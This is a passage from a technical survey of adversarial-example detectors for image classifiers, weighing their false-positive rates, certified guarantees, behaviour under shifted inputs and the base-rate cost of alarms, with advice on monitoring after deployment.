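The system in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, by Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart, replaces the original classifier with five networks trained together. Each network ranks the labels for an image, counting from 0, and the system adds up each label's ranks. The lowest total is the networks' disagreement on that image. If three networks rank "cat" first, two rank it third and no other label has a lower total, the disagreement is 4. The system would accept this image under the CIFAR-10 threshold of 5 and reject it under the MNIST threshold of 2.

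Bagnall and colleagues report accuracy on all images, as if the system never refused, and on accepted images only. They also tested images with a small amount of random, non-adversarial noise. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| Test images | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, accepted images | Flagged | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 98.5% | 98.8% | 0.9% | 97.9% |
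| MNIST, random noise | 97.3% | 99.7% | 30.4% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 81.6% | 83.9% | 4.6% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 76.9% | 83.9% | 39.2% | 51.0% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, refusals reduced the share of correct answers by only about 1.6 points, because the ensemble had misclassified roughly two-thirds of the refused images. The loss was much larger on the noisy MNIST images, where the ensemble could label 97.3% correctly but users would get a correct answer for only 69.4%. The training method makes such refusals likely, since it penalizes the networks for agreeing about randomly perturbed images even when they agree on the right label.

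Bagnall and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the same kind of network after ordinary training, so their results don't show how much the new training objective reduced accuracy. They suggest avoiding this loss by using the ensemble only as a detector and sending accepted images to a separate, stronger classifier. If that classifier were 95% accurate and the detector refused the same 4.6% of clean images, the system would correctly classify between 90.4% and 95% of all clean images.

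### An ensemble trained on its members' attacks

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, also trained every member from scratch. For each member, they generated adversarial examples against it, then trained that member to label them correctly and the others to spread their probabilities evenly over all classes. An attack on the finished ensemble should therefore produce an unusually uncertain average prediction, which the system can flag.

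In the version designed for detection, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.0% with two small convolutional networks and 87.2% with three. With larger ResNets, it was 91.0% with two and 91.6% with three. Bui and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement. It is one over their baselines, which reached about 76% with the small networks and 85% to 86% with the larger ones, but those baselines were ensembles trained on adversarial examples, which usually lowers clean accuracy. The baselines included no ensemble with standard training. The single ResNet-20 that Sun and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 92.03%, though this comparison is rough because the networks and training differ.

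The accuracy figures also leave out refusals. Bui and colleagues report detection only as AUROC, which was 0.934 for the weakest attack they tried, with changes of up to 1/255. They don't give a false positive rate at any threshold. If an operator set that rate to 5%, the three-member ResNet ensemble would have a system accuracy between 86.6% and 91.6%. At the lower end, the ensemble would lose almost all of its advantage over the baselines.

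### Two distances and one set of features

*KoALA*, by Li and Shoukry, starts from an existing classifier but replaces its final layer. In the CIFAR-10 version, each class has a prototype, which is the average of the features that the rest of the network computes for that class's training images. The system looks for the prototype nearest to a new image twice, using two measures of distance:

- The KL divergence, Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ), where c is the prototype and p the image's features. Li and Shoukry chose it because it responds to small changes spread over many features.
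- An L0 distance, which counts the features that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference. They chose it to catch large changes in a few features.

If both measures select the same class, the system returns that label. Otherwise it flags the image and gives no answer.

Li and Shoukry call KoALA plug-and-play, but it requires fine-tuning the rest of the network on clean images. Without fine-tuning, the two measures disagreed so often that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5.26%. A service that adopts KoALA therefore no longer runs its original classifier, so it can't use that classifier's clean accuracy as KoALA's.

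The published figures for KoALA's clean accuracy conflict. The original ResNet-18 had 95.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning for both measures, its accuracy is 94.78% in a comparison of training objectives, 85.04% in a comparison of detectors and 74.48% in a test of whether fine-tuning is necessary. Li and Shoukry don't explain the differences.

The raw counts agree with the highest figure. The system flagged or mislabelled 260 of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, so it accepted and correctly labelled 94.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, where Li and Shoukry used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, the system flagged or mislabelled 2,206 of 5,000. Its accuracy was therefore 55.88%, exactly the clean accuracy published for that model, which had 57.88% before fine-tuning. On these figures, the whole system loses about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on Tiny ImageNet. However, the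 comparison of detectors lists the CIFAR-10 detection rates of 64% to 66% beside the clean accuracy of 85.04%, a loss of about 10 points, so an operator can't assume that those detection rates come with the smaller loss.

The detection rate in that comparison covers only images that the system recognised as clean before the attack. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the attack, because it gives no credit for images the detector would have flagged anyway. But it also prevents false positives from directly affecting the score. A detector that flagged 9,900 of 10,000 clean images could still score 100% by catching attacks on the other 100. The comparison gives no clean accuracy or false positive rate for feature squeezing and MagNet, so readers can't tell from the detection rates whether *KoALA* offers a better trade-off.

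KoALA also has a mathematical guarantee, and it produced no false positives and missed no attacks on images that met the guarantee's conditions. With changes of up to 2/255, 3,345 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images qualified. All 260 clean images that were flagged or mislabelled were among the other 1,655, a rate of 15.7%. Only 510 of the Tiny ImageNet images qualified. The guarantee applies only if both measures give the right class for the clean image, so the absence of false positives among qualifying images is not an independent finding. An operator also cannot restrict the system to qualifying images, because the conditions depend on an image's true class, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

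### Models that already run side by side

A self-driving system may already run several vision models on every camera image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, used two of these as a detector without changing either. An object-detection model draws boxes around cars, people and signs, while an instance-segmentation model outlines the shape of each object. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently. The consistency score is

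C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of objects that the two models find and M is the number of matches. If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight and seven match, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. The system flags the image if the score falls below a threshold.

Of the four disagreement designs, only this one leaves the original models unchanged, so their clean performance also stays the same. On a set of driving scenes, the object-detection models scored between 28.7 and 31.8 and the segmentation models between 19.8 and 21.0 on mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, when Chen, Monteuuis and Petit rebuilt one object-detection model with a published method for making it robust, its clean score fell from 30.2 to 19.8, though they note that better tuning might recover some of the loss.

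The system can still flag clean images even though it leaves the models unchanged. The average consistency score on clean images was 0.91 for one pair of models, but scores vary between images, and Chen, Monteuuis and Petit warn that a threshold as high as 0.75 would cause false positives. Results also depend on which models are paired. One segmentation model detected many nonexistent objects even in clean images, which lowered its agreement with the other model in the pair. Pairs with similar architectures worked best, with AUROC values of up to 0.999. The researchers also report a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs, but they don't give the false positive rate at the threshold used for that result.

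Even a low false positive rate could matter in a car. The detector processed 20 images a second in tests, so a 1% rate would mean one false alarm every five seconds on average, probably in clusters because successive images are similar. In a road test with an altered stop sign, the car only logged the alarm, so the test doesn't show how a false alarm would affect its driving.

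## Choosing how large an attack to cover, and its price in false positives

With most detectors, the operator chooses a false positive rate (FPR) and then measures how many attacks the detector catches. With others, the operator chooses the perturbation budget ε, the largest alteration the detector must catch, and then measures how many clean inputs it flags. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, by Rui Zhang, Youwen Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes detectors of this second kind and reports their FPR at a range of budgets.

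### How a budget becomes a threshold

A classifier gives every class a score and returns the class with the highest one. The margin, q, is the gap between the top two scores. If two images are a distance d apart, their lists of scores are at most L × d apart, where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. Both distances are L2.

Suppose an alteration of size ε or less turns a cat into a "dog". The cat score used to lead the dog score by at least the original margin, q(x), and now trails it by at least the new margin, q(x′). The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(x) + q(x′). When a list of scores moves by L × ε, the difference between two of its entries can change by at most √2 × L × ε, so

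q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The detector never sees the original image, but it can use the fact that q(x) isn't negative. It flags every image with

q < √2 · L · ε

This catches every successful alteration within the budget, whatever method the attacker used. If, for example, L is 2 and the budget is 0.1, the threshold is 0.28. Three images show the effect.

- A clean cat has a margin of 0.15. An attacker makes the classifier call it a dog, but the new margin can't exceed 0.13, so the detector flags the altered image.
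- The same cat without any alteration also falls below 0.28, so the detector flags it by mistake.
- A clean truck has a margin of 1.0 and passes. If the operator raises the budget to 0.5, the threshold becomes 1.41 and the detector flags the truck too.

The FPR is the share of clean images whose margins are below the threshold. The threshold is proportional to ε, so increasing ε can add false positives but never remove any.

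### Detectors for ordinary classifiers

For an ordinary network, the provable bounds on L are too large to be useful. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the standard way and got 87.5% clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.14, they couldn't guarantee the label of any correctly classified test image. A detector that relied on such a bound would reject every image the network classified correctly.

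Rui Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately around each input. Their simpler detector attacks the input in up to ten small steps within distance ε, stopping if the label changes. It estimates L from the resulting fall in the margin. When this estimate is substituted into the published test, most of the terms cancel, and the test simply flags the input if the detector's attack changes its label.

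An adversarial example should fail this test because the original image, which has a different label, lies within ε of it. A clean image near a decision boundary (the border between two classes) also fails, because an image with a different label lies within ε of it. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues use the same idea in their neighbourhood search.

The local-centroid detector adds another search, which climbs from the input towards images with larger margins. The point it reaches is the local centroid. Inputs near a boundary tend to be further from their centroids, so the detector flags an input when

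distance to centroid ≥ (q(centroid) + q(attacked copy)) / (√2 · L′) − ε

where L′ is the local estimate of L, and both margins are measured for the input's own label. If the two detectors use the same attacked copy, the local-centroid detector flags everything that the simpler one flags and possibly more. In the main CIFAR-10 test its FPR was higher by about one percentage point at most, but in some other CIFAR-10 tests the gap was five to eight points.

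### The price on CIFAR-10

Rui Zhang and colleagues tested the local-centroid detector on VGG16, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At each budget, it caught all of about 500 successful examples of an iterative gradient attack. It caught at least 99.8% of the examples from three other attacks. The team measured the false-positive rate on the full test set of 10,000 images.

| Budget ε | Size if spread evenly, in brightness steps per colour value | Attacks that succeed without a detector | FPR | Highest possible system accuracy |
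|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 9% to 11% | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% to 26% | 29.9% | 70.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 61% to 81% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 79% to 99% | 93.6% | 6.4% |

The last column is one minus the FPR. The range in the third column runs from a standard attack to one tailored to the detectors.

Rui Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a detector "preserves clean accuracy". This is true of the classifier alone, but a user of the whole system gets a correct label for at most 70.1% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and at most 6.4% at ε = 0.5. The paper doesn't give VGG16's clean accuracy, so the exact loss is unknown. If VGG16's clean accuracy were 93%, the system would lose at least 22.9 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

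The paper calls the FPR relatively high and recommends budgets of 0.1 or less for this network. It treats refusals as a deliberate tradeoff, where a refused input leads to human review in content moderation, a second check in access control or a safe stop in a car. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one input in 1,000 came from an attacker using the stronger attack, the detector at ε = 0.1 would refuse about 1,140 clean images for each successful attack it stopped.

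An L∞ version of the detector flagged 80% of clean images at a budget of 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. The main reason seems to be the size of the budget, though Rui Zhang and colleagues attribute the high rates to looser estimates of L under L∞. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.43, and their L2 detector flagged 87% of clean images at 0.4 and 94% at 0.5. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the L2 distance can reach 1.7, and the L2 detector already flagged 99.7% of clean images at 1.0.

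### Detectors with a fixed false positive rate

False-positive rates were lower on ImageNet classifiers. Rui Zhang and colleagues compared their local-centroid detector with A²D on ViT-B/16, a transformer network, using 500 images. A²D measures how much an input must change before its label changes, and flags inputs that need an unusually small change. Its cut-off doesn't depend on the declared budget, so its FPR is the same at every budget.

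| Budget ε | Local centroid, detection | Local centroid, FPR | A²D, detection | A²D, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

At the two smaller budgets, the local-centroid detector is better on both measures, though the 3.6% is based on only 18 flags. At the two larger budgets, it catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. For a classifier with 80% clean accuracy, an FPR of 26.6% would lower system accuracy by at least 6.6 points, while A²D's rate might lower it by anywhere from 0 to 11.2 points.

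These budgets are also small for photographs of this size. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can change about 650 of the roughly 150,000 colour values by one brightness step each, and with ε = 1.0, about 65,000. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an L2 distance of up to 6.1, which is far larger than any budget in the table.

ContraNet tries to reconstruct an image from the label the classifier gave it, and flags the image if the match is poor. On CIFAR-10 it had a constant FPR of 9.0% and caught between 74.6% and 87.8% of the attacks. Its detection rate was lowest at ε = 0.3, where the local-centroid detector caught every attack but refused 75.8% of clean images. An operator who needs to answer most inputs could reasonably prefer ContraNet at that attack size, despite the missed attacks. Neither ContraNet nor A²D offers a guarantee against unseen attacks.

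Another baseline, randomized smoothing, had a higher FPR at large ε than it needed to. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A larger majority guarantees that the result won't change within a larger radius, and the baseline flags an image if that radius is below ε. On ResNet-50, an older ImageNet network, its FPR jumped from 51% at ε = 0.5 to 100% at 0.6. Rui Zhang and colleagues used only 512 noisy copies per image. At the usual 99.9% confidence and their noise level, even a unanimous vote among 512 copies guarantees a radius of only about 0.55, so the detector had to flag every image when ε was larger. Using more copies would raise that limit but take longer to process.

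### Certified and merely observed detections

The rule with a proven L is an example of certified detection, in which a mathematical proof guarantees that the detector catches every successful attack within the budget. Tramèr had already linked certified detection to robust classification in theory, but his construction takes too much computation to deploy.

A local estimate of L can be too low, so the practical detectors have no guarantee for every input. Rui Zhang and colleagues therefore report a certified share, which is the share of successful attacks in their tests that the detector caught and that also met a sufficient condition for guaranteed detection. On CIFAR-10, the local-centroid detector caught 100% of the attacks at all four budgets, but the certified share was 62.4%, 75.0%, 80.4% and 78.8%. On ViT-B/16, the certified share ranged from 63.0% to 77.5%. The remaining detections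 were observed in experiments but not guaranteed, and a different attack might evade the detector.

An operator looking at a live input can't check the condition, because doing so requires the clean original, which only a tester has. The certified share also depends on the attack. Under the attack tailored to the detectors, it fell to between 5.0% and 30.5% on CIFAR-10, although the detector still caught every example.

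Searching harder for a high local value of L certifies more attacks but also raises the threshold. At ε = 0.1, this increased the share of attacks certified on CIFAR-10 from 75.0% to 89.5% and raised the FPR by 2.0 points. At ε = 0.3, the share rose from 80.4% to 97.0%, but the FPR rose by 7.3 points to about 83%.

Researchers who study patch attacks, in which the attacker replaces a small region of the image, define the certified share differently. In *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a clean image is certified if every alteration that changes its label would trigger a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) adds that no harmful input could escape detection if all clean images met this condition. This share covers every permitted attack on the certified images, while the share in the CIFAR-10 experiments covers only the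 attacks the testers generated, so the two percentages are not comparable.

### Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Full certification requires a network with a small, known L, and designing a network this way usually lowers its clean accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network, CRM, to keep correctly classified images far from the decision boundaries, and computed tighter bounds on how fast its scores can change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, built SortNet from operations that can't enlarge a change in their input, which keeps L at 1 under the L∞ measure.

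Both papers report certified accuracy, the share of clean images that the network labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same under any alteration within the budget. This equals the system accuracy of a detector that flags any image whose guaranteed radius is below ε, because that detector accepts the images whose labels provably stay the same and flags the rest.

| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | Clean accuracy | System accuracy with the certified detector |
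|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | L2, 0.14 | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| CRM, same architecture | L2, 0.14 | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| SortNet, trained for the smaller budget | L∞, 2/255 | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| SortNet, trained for the larger budget | L∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Replacing the standard network with CRM and adding the detector would lower accuracy on clean images by 23.3 points. The change of network accounts for 12.7 points and refusals for 10.7 (the sum differs because of rounding). Without a detector, CRM would label 74.8% of clean images correctly and would still resist every attack within the budget on 64.2% of all clean images. Adding the detector ensures that successful attacks on the other correctly labelled images end in a refusal instead of a wrong label.

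Rui Zhang and colleagues used SortNet to test their fully certified rule. It caught every attack, with an FPR of 10.5% at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. In their discussion, however, they give the fully certified detector's FPR at ε = 0.5 as 35–41%. That range matches the results table's figures for the two partly certified detectors with local estimates, 35.3% and 40.7%. The difference matters to a user because an FPR of 58.5% limits system accuracy to 41.5%, while 35.3% would allow up to 64.7%.

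The same table also gives different FPRs for two rules that should be identical. At ε = 0.5, the fully certified rule has an FPR of 58.5%, while a detector that flags images when SortNet's own certified radius is below ε has an FPR of 86.0%. The certified radius is q / (√2 · L), so it is below ε exactly when q is below √2 · L · ε, which is the fully certified rule's condition for flagging an image.

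The choice of distance may partly explain the lower FPR. SortNet's constant of 1 holds for L∞, while the experiments use L2 budgets. SortNet's design allows an L2 alteration of size ε to move two scores by ε each in opposite directions, closing a gap of 2ε. A threshold of √2 × ε would flag fewer clean images, but SortNet's proven constant wouldn't justify a guarantee at that threshold. The paper doesn't explain how it converted between the two distances, so the lower FPR is uncertain evidence of a better certified detector.

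### Retraining the classifier to reduce false positives

If small margins cause the false positives, a classifier with larger margins should have fewer. Rui Zhang and colleagues retrained VGG16 on adversarial examples with L2 alterations of up to 0.5, to teach it to give each altered image the same label as the original. This tends to push the decision boundaries away from the training images. They also tried training on images with random noise. The table gives the FPR of the local-centroid detector.

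| Budget ε | Standard training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 13.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 51.5% | 32.2% |

Adversarial training cut the false positive rate at ε = 0.5 by about two-thirds, which raised the highest possible system accuracy at that budget from 6.4% to 67.8%. The detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks at every budget.

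The retrained network is a different classifier, though, and the paper doesn't report clean accuracy for it or for the original. Fazlyab and colleagues note that adversarial training may hurt accuracy on clean examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun, Wang and colleagues, it lowered one network's clean accuracy by about 14 points. Their limit of 8/255 under L∞ allows larger alterations than 0.5 under L2, so VGG16 may well have lost less accuracy.

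The missing accuracy figure matters most when ε is small. If adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 85%, system accuracy at ε = 0.05 would be between 77.4% and 84.4% with the original network and between 81% and 85% with the retrained one, so either could be better. At ε = 0.5, system accuracy would be at most 6.4% with the original network and at least 52.8% with the retrained one, so adversarial training would be clearly better despite the substantial loss of clean accuracy.

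An operator can sometimes get larger margins by choosing another ready-made classifier. On ImageNet, the same detector at ε = 1.0 flagged 53.5% of clean images with ResNet-50 and 26.6% with ViT-B/16. An FPR published for one classifier is therefore a poor predictor of the FPR for another, even with the same detector and ε.

### Guarantees that limit false alarms

A guarantee can instead limit the number of clean inputs flagged, while allowing some attacks through. The conformal threshold is one example, though it controls only the average FPR. This kind of guarantee suits an operator who has to keep a service usable.

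Rui Zhang and colleagues place the Certifiable Taboo Trap in this group. They say it guarantees that clean samples won't be flagged, but may miss real attacks. In *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead promise certifiable detection of adversarial inputs for certain L∞ sizes, under an assumption they consider reasonable. An operator would need to check which property the proof establishes before relying on it.

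In the comparison by Rui Zhang and colleagues, the Taboo Trap did behave like a detector with a limit on false alarms. Its false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.4% with a loose threshold and 3.0% with a strict one, regardless of the perturbation budget. The rates below are for an iterative attack.

| Budget ε | Taboo Trap, loose (FPR 6.4%) | Taboo Trap, strict (FPR 3.0%) | Local centroid, detection | Local centroid, FPR |
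|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.3% | 16.6% | 100% | 3.0% |
| 0.02 | 70.3% | 49.9% | 100% | 6.0% |

The local-centroid detector was clearly better at these tiny perturbation sizes. The choice was harder against a single-step attack at ε = 0.04, where the strict Taboo Trap caught 93.1% at an FPR of 3.0% and the local-centroid detector caught 100% at an FPR of 13.0%.

An operator who wants to limit both false alarms and missed attacks needs a classifier with few clean inputs near its decision boundaries. On the standard VGG16, the local-centroid detector can cover attacks with a budget of only about 0.01 if the FPR must not exceed 3%. An attacker with that budget can change six of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness step each.

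## Checking false positives on the inputs a deployed system receives

An FPR measured on a benchmark describes the clean images in that benchmark. Testers usually draw the calibration and test images from the same collection, so the measured rate tends to be close to the target. A deployed system also receives photos from new cameras, photos that apps have compressed or resized, photos taken with rain on the lens, and kinds of picture that the benchmark doesn't include. These inputs are still clean, so flagging any of them is a false positive.

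### How a change in the inputs moves the rate

The detector's threshold stays fixed when the scores of clean inputs shift, so the FPR changes. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 3.4%, and a full standard deviation raises it to 9.2%. The proportional increase is larger for stricter targets. The full-deviation shift multiplies a 1% FPR by about nine, but a 0.1% FPR by about 18. Scores can also fall, which lowers the FPR but may let more attacks through.

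SAEgis, the detector for vision-language models, had both problems after the same change of images. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, the researchers chose its features using one attack at a time. The table shows the one-layer version's results on 100 clean and 100 attacked medical images, first with features and a threshold chosen on medical images, then with both chosen on everyday pictures. The false positives are calculated from the published precision and recall.

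| Attack | Medical setup: clean flagged | Medical setup: attacks caught | Everyday setup: clean flagged | Everyday setup: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 1 | 88 | 41 | 92 |
| M-Attack | 1 | 79 | 1 | 66 |
| FOA-Attack | 2 | 84 | 1 | 72 |

With the features chosen for SSA-CWA, clean medical images scored higher than everyday pictures, so the threshold was too low. With the features chosen for M-Attack, the medical images scored lower, so the threshold was too high. An operator who tracked just the false positives would have noticed only the threshold that was too low.

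### Noise, compression and new photographs

Mild noise can raise the FPR. Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble flagged 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 39.2% of those with a little random noise. The FPR has risen less for other detectors, though often in narrower tests.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* concludes that its detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks. The evidence comes from CIFAR-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The paper gives results only for Gaussian noise, so they don't show how the detector would handle the other kinds, such as fog or compression. With Gaussian noise, detection accuracy was 96.43%, precision 0.97 and recall 0.96. If half the test images were noisy but unattacked, these figures imply an FPR of about 3%. The paper's results for a standard attack on undamaged CIFAR-10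 images imply a rate of 2% to 3%, so the noise made little difference.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that images are often compressed or resized on upload. It studied a related kind of detector, which tells AI-generated images from real ones, and found that JPEG compression and blur lowered the detectors' performance even without an attack.

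*Feature-Filter* (2021) tested its detector on ImageNet photographs with three kinds of noise. In one version of the test, the detector passed close to 95% of the images with Poisson noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. That is an FPR of about 5%. However, the test used only images where the noise had not changed the classifier's answer, so the FPR over all noisy images may well be higher.

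Even new photographs of familiar objects can raise the false-positive rate. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared batches of 50 images with 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, using two measures of how the classifier's features vary. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean pictures in the same ten classes, the first measure flagged 7.8% of batches and the second 9.8%. The first measure had flagged 5% to 6% in a separate test with smaller batches of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These rates are for batches, so they don't give the share of single images that a detector would flag.

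Raising the threshold solved most of this problem. When Zhou and colleagues raised it until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches were above it, both measures still caught more than 99.5% of batches attacked with a budget of 4/255. There would be less room to raise the threshold without missing attacks if the attacks were smaller or only a few images in each batch were altered.

Researchers don't always count flags on corrupted images as false positives. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) tested three models on Corrupted MNIST, whose digits people can still read easily. The models almost always flagged the corrupted images, and the paper treats this as a success because ordinary classifiers mislabel many of them.

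This view has some merit, since flagging a misclassified image doesn't lower the system's accuracy. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) found that, at every level of severity, its detector's scores differed between images where corruption harmed the classifier's predictions and images where it did not. The paper proposes using the detector to monitor harmful changes in the data. But flags on correctly classified images still lower accuracy, so an operator needs to measure the FPR, the clean accuracy, and the share of images that are both correctly classified and flagged, all on damaged images.

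Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) recommended in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that researchers consider testing future defences on sets of corrupted images such as ImageNet-C. A useful report on a detector would give the FPR for each kind and severity of corruption, with the threshold fixed beforehand on uncorrupted images.

### From simulated to real particle collisions

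Physicists often train classifiers on simulated collisions, because the simulation records which particles produced each event. They then apply the classifiers to real collisions, which have no such labels. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adversarial-example detector trained on simulated collisions would work on real ones.

Their classifier distinguishes particle jets produced by pairs of top quarks from those produced by pairs of W bosons, using 87 measurements per event. Their attack, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated events to change the classifier's output while keeping the overall distribution of each measurement, and the linear correlations between measurements, close to the original. Physicists' usual checks would therefore be unlikely to reveal the changes. The concern is that simulations may differ from reality in ways those checks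 miss, rather than that someone might sabotage the data. Over ten runs, the attack changed the classifier's output on an average of 67.5% of events.

In each run, Bechtle and colleagues trained a detector on clean and altered simulated events. They then ran the detectors on real events that CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, recorded in 2012, and labelled them all as clean. Here a high score means "clean", so an event passes if its score is above the threshold, and raising the threshold flags more events.

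Bechtle and colleagues report that around 80% of clean events passed the detector even at thresholds above 0.8, with nearly the same average for real and simulated events. The false positive rate was therefore about 20% on both. Results varied more between runs on the real events, so a single trained detector could be further from the average there.

This is good evidence that an FPR can carry over from simulated to real data, but the rate is high. Most services couldn't refuse a fifth of their users' inputs, though a physicist with plenty of events may be able to discard that share.

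The researchers also warn against assuming that every real clean event behaves like its simulated counterpart, because the detectors flagged some of the real events. Two equal averages can conceal different mistakes. In a further test on simulated events, Bechtle and colleagues counted how many of the ten detectors flagged each clean event. If the detectors had made their mistakes at random, with an average rate of p, the expected number of events flagged by exactly k of them would be

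N × C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where N is the number of events. Significantly more events than this had two, three or four flags. Some clean events therefore look adversarial to several separately trained detectors. If the same happens in a service, retraining the detector may not help a user whose ordinary pictures it keeps flagging.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even if the FPR stays at its benchmark value, most alarms may be false. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% FPR produces these alarms:

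- It catches 99 of the 100 attacks.
- It flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the FPR. Even a perfect detection rate would barely change the result here, because the false alarms come from a group 9,999 times as large as the attacks.

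Security researchers call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that effective intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and finds that it is still unclear how low that rate must be.

The acceptable false positive rate depends partly on how many alarms people can review. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm can review 240 in an eight-hour day. In the table, the detection rate is fixed at 99%, and the last column gives the minimum number of clean inputs needed to set a conformal threshold for each target false positive rate.

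| FPR | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed | Calibration inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 43 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 5 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 1 | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 1 | 99,999 |

An operator can also start from the number of reviewers. If they can check R alarms a day out of N inputs, the highest affordable rate is

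F = (R − πND) / ((1 − π)N)

Ten reviewers can check 2,400 alarms, so the FPR can be at most 0.23%. That is well below the preset targets of 1% to 10% in Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison. The operator should aim even lower because false alarms can arrive in bursts.

A lower FPR usually means missing more attacks. The bell-curve detector that catches 50% of attacks at a 1% FPR catches only 22% at 0.1% and 8% at 0.01%. Published detection rates can be low even at higher FPRs. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that its detector caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on IMDb film reviews at FPRs of 1% and 5%.

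*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They would still rather have analysts sift through the alarms than miss real attacks, an approach that works only while the analysts can keep up.

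### Monitoring after launch

No one seems to have published a false positive rate for an adversarial-example detector in everyday use, so operators have to measure their own. A sensible first step is to run the detector on live inputs for a week or two, recording flags without acting on them, and then to continue monitoring after launch.

1. **Recalibrate on recent clean data.** Zhou and colleagues note that their method relies on clean reference images that represent what the system receives in deployment. Live inputs are representative but may include attacks. If one in 10,000 is an attack, this hardly affects a 1% target, but at a 0.01% target the attacks could account for every score above the threshold. Inputs from trusted users or the operator's own cameras are safer, provided they cover the same range of conditions.
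2. **Track the flag rate by type of input and user group.** Suppose the FPR is 1% for most users but 20% for the 5% who have an older phone. The overall rate is 1.95%, which gives little hint that one group loses a fifth of its pictures. *TASTE* (2026), which tests detectors of unfamiliar inputs, found that their performance varied substantially with the dataset and the kind of corruption. Useful groups therefore include camera model, file format, lighting and language, as well as region or customer type.
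3. **Audit a random sample of flags.** A reviewer supplies the correct label for each sampled input and compares it with the classifier's answer. The sample has to be random within each group, because complaints come only from people who noticed a refusal and took the trouble to report it.
4. **Measure the FPR again after every update.** A new camera app, classifier or detector can change the scores.

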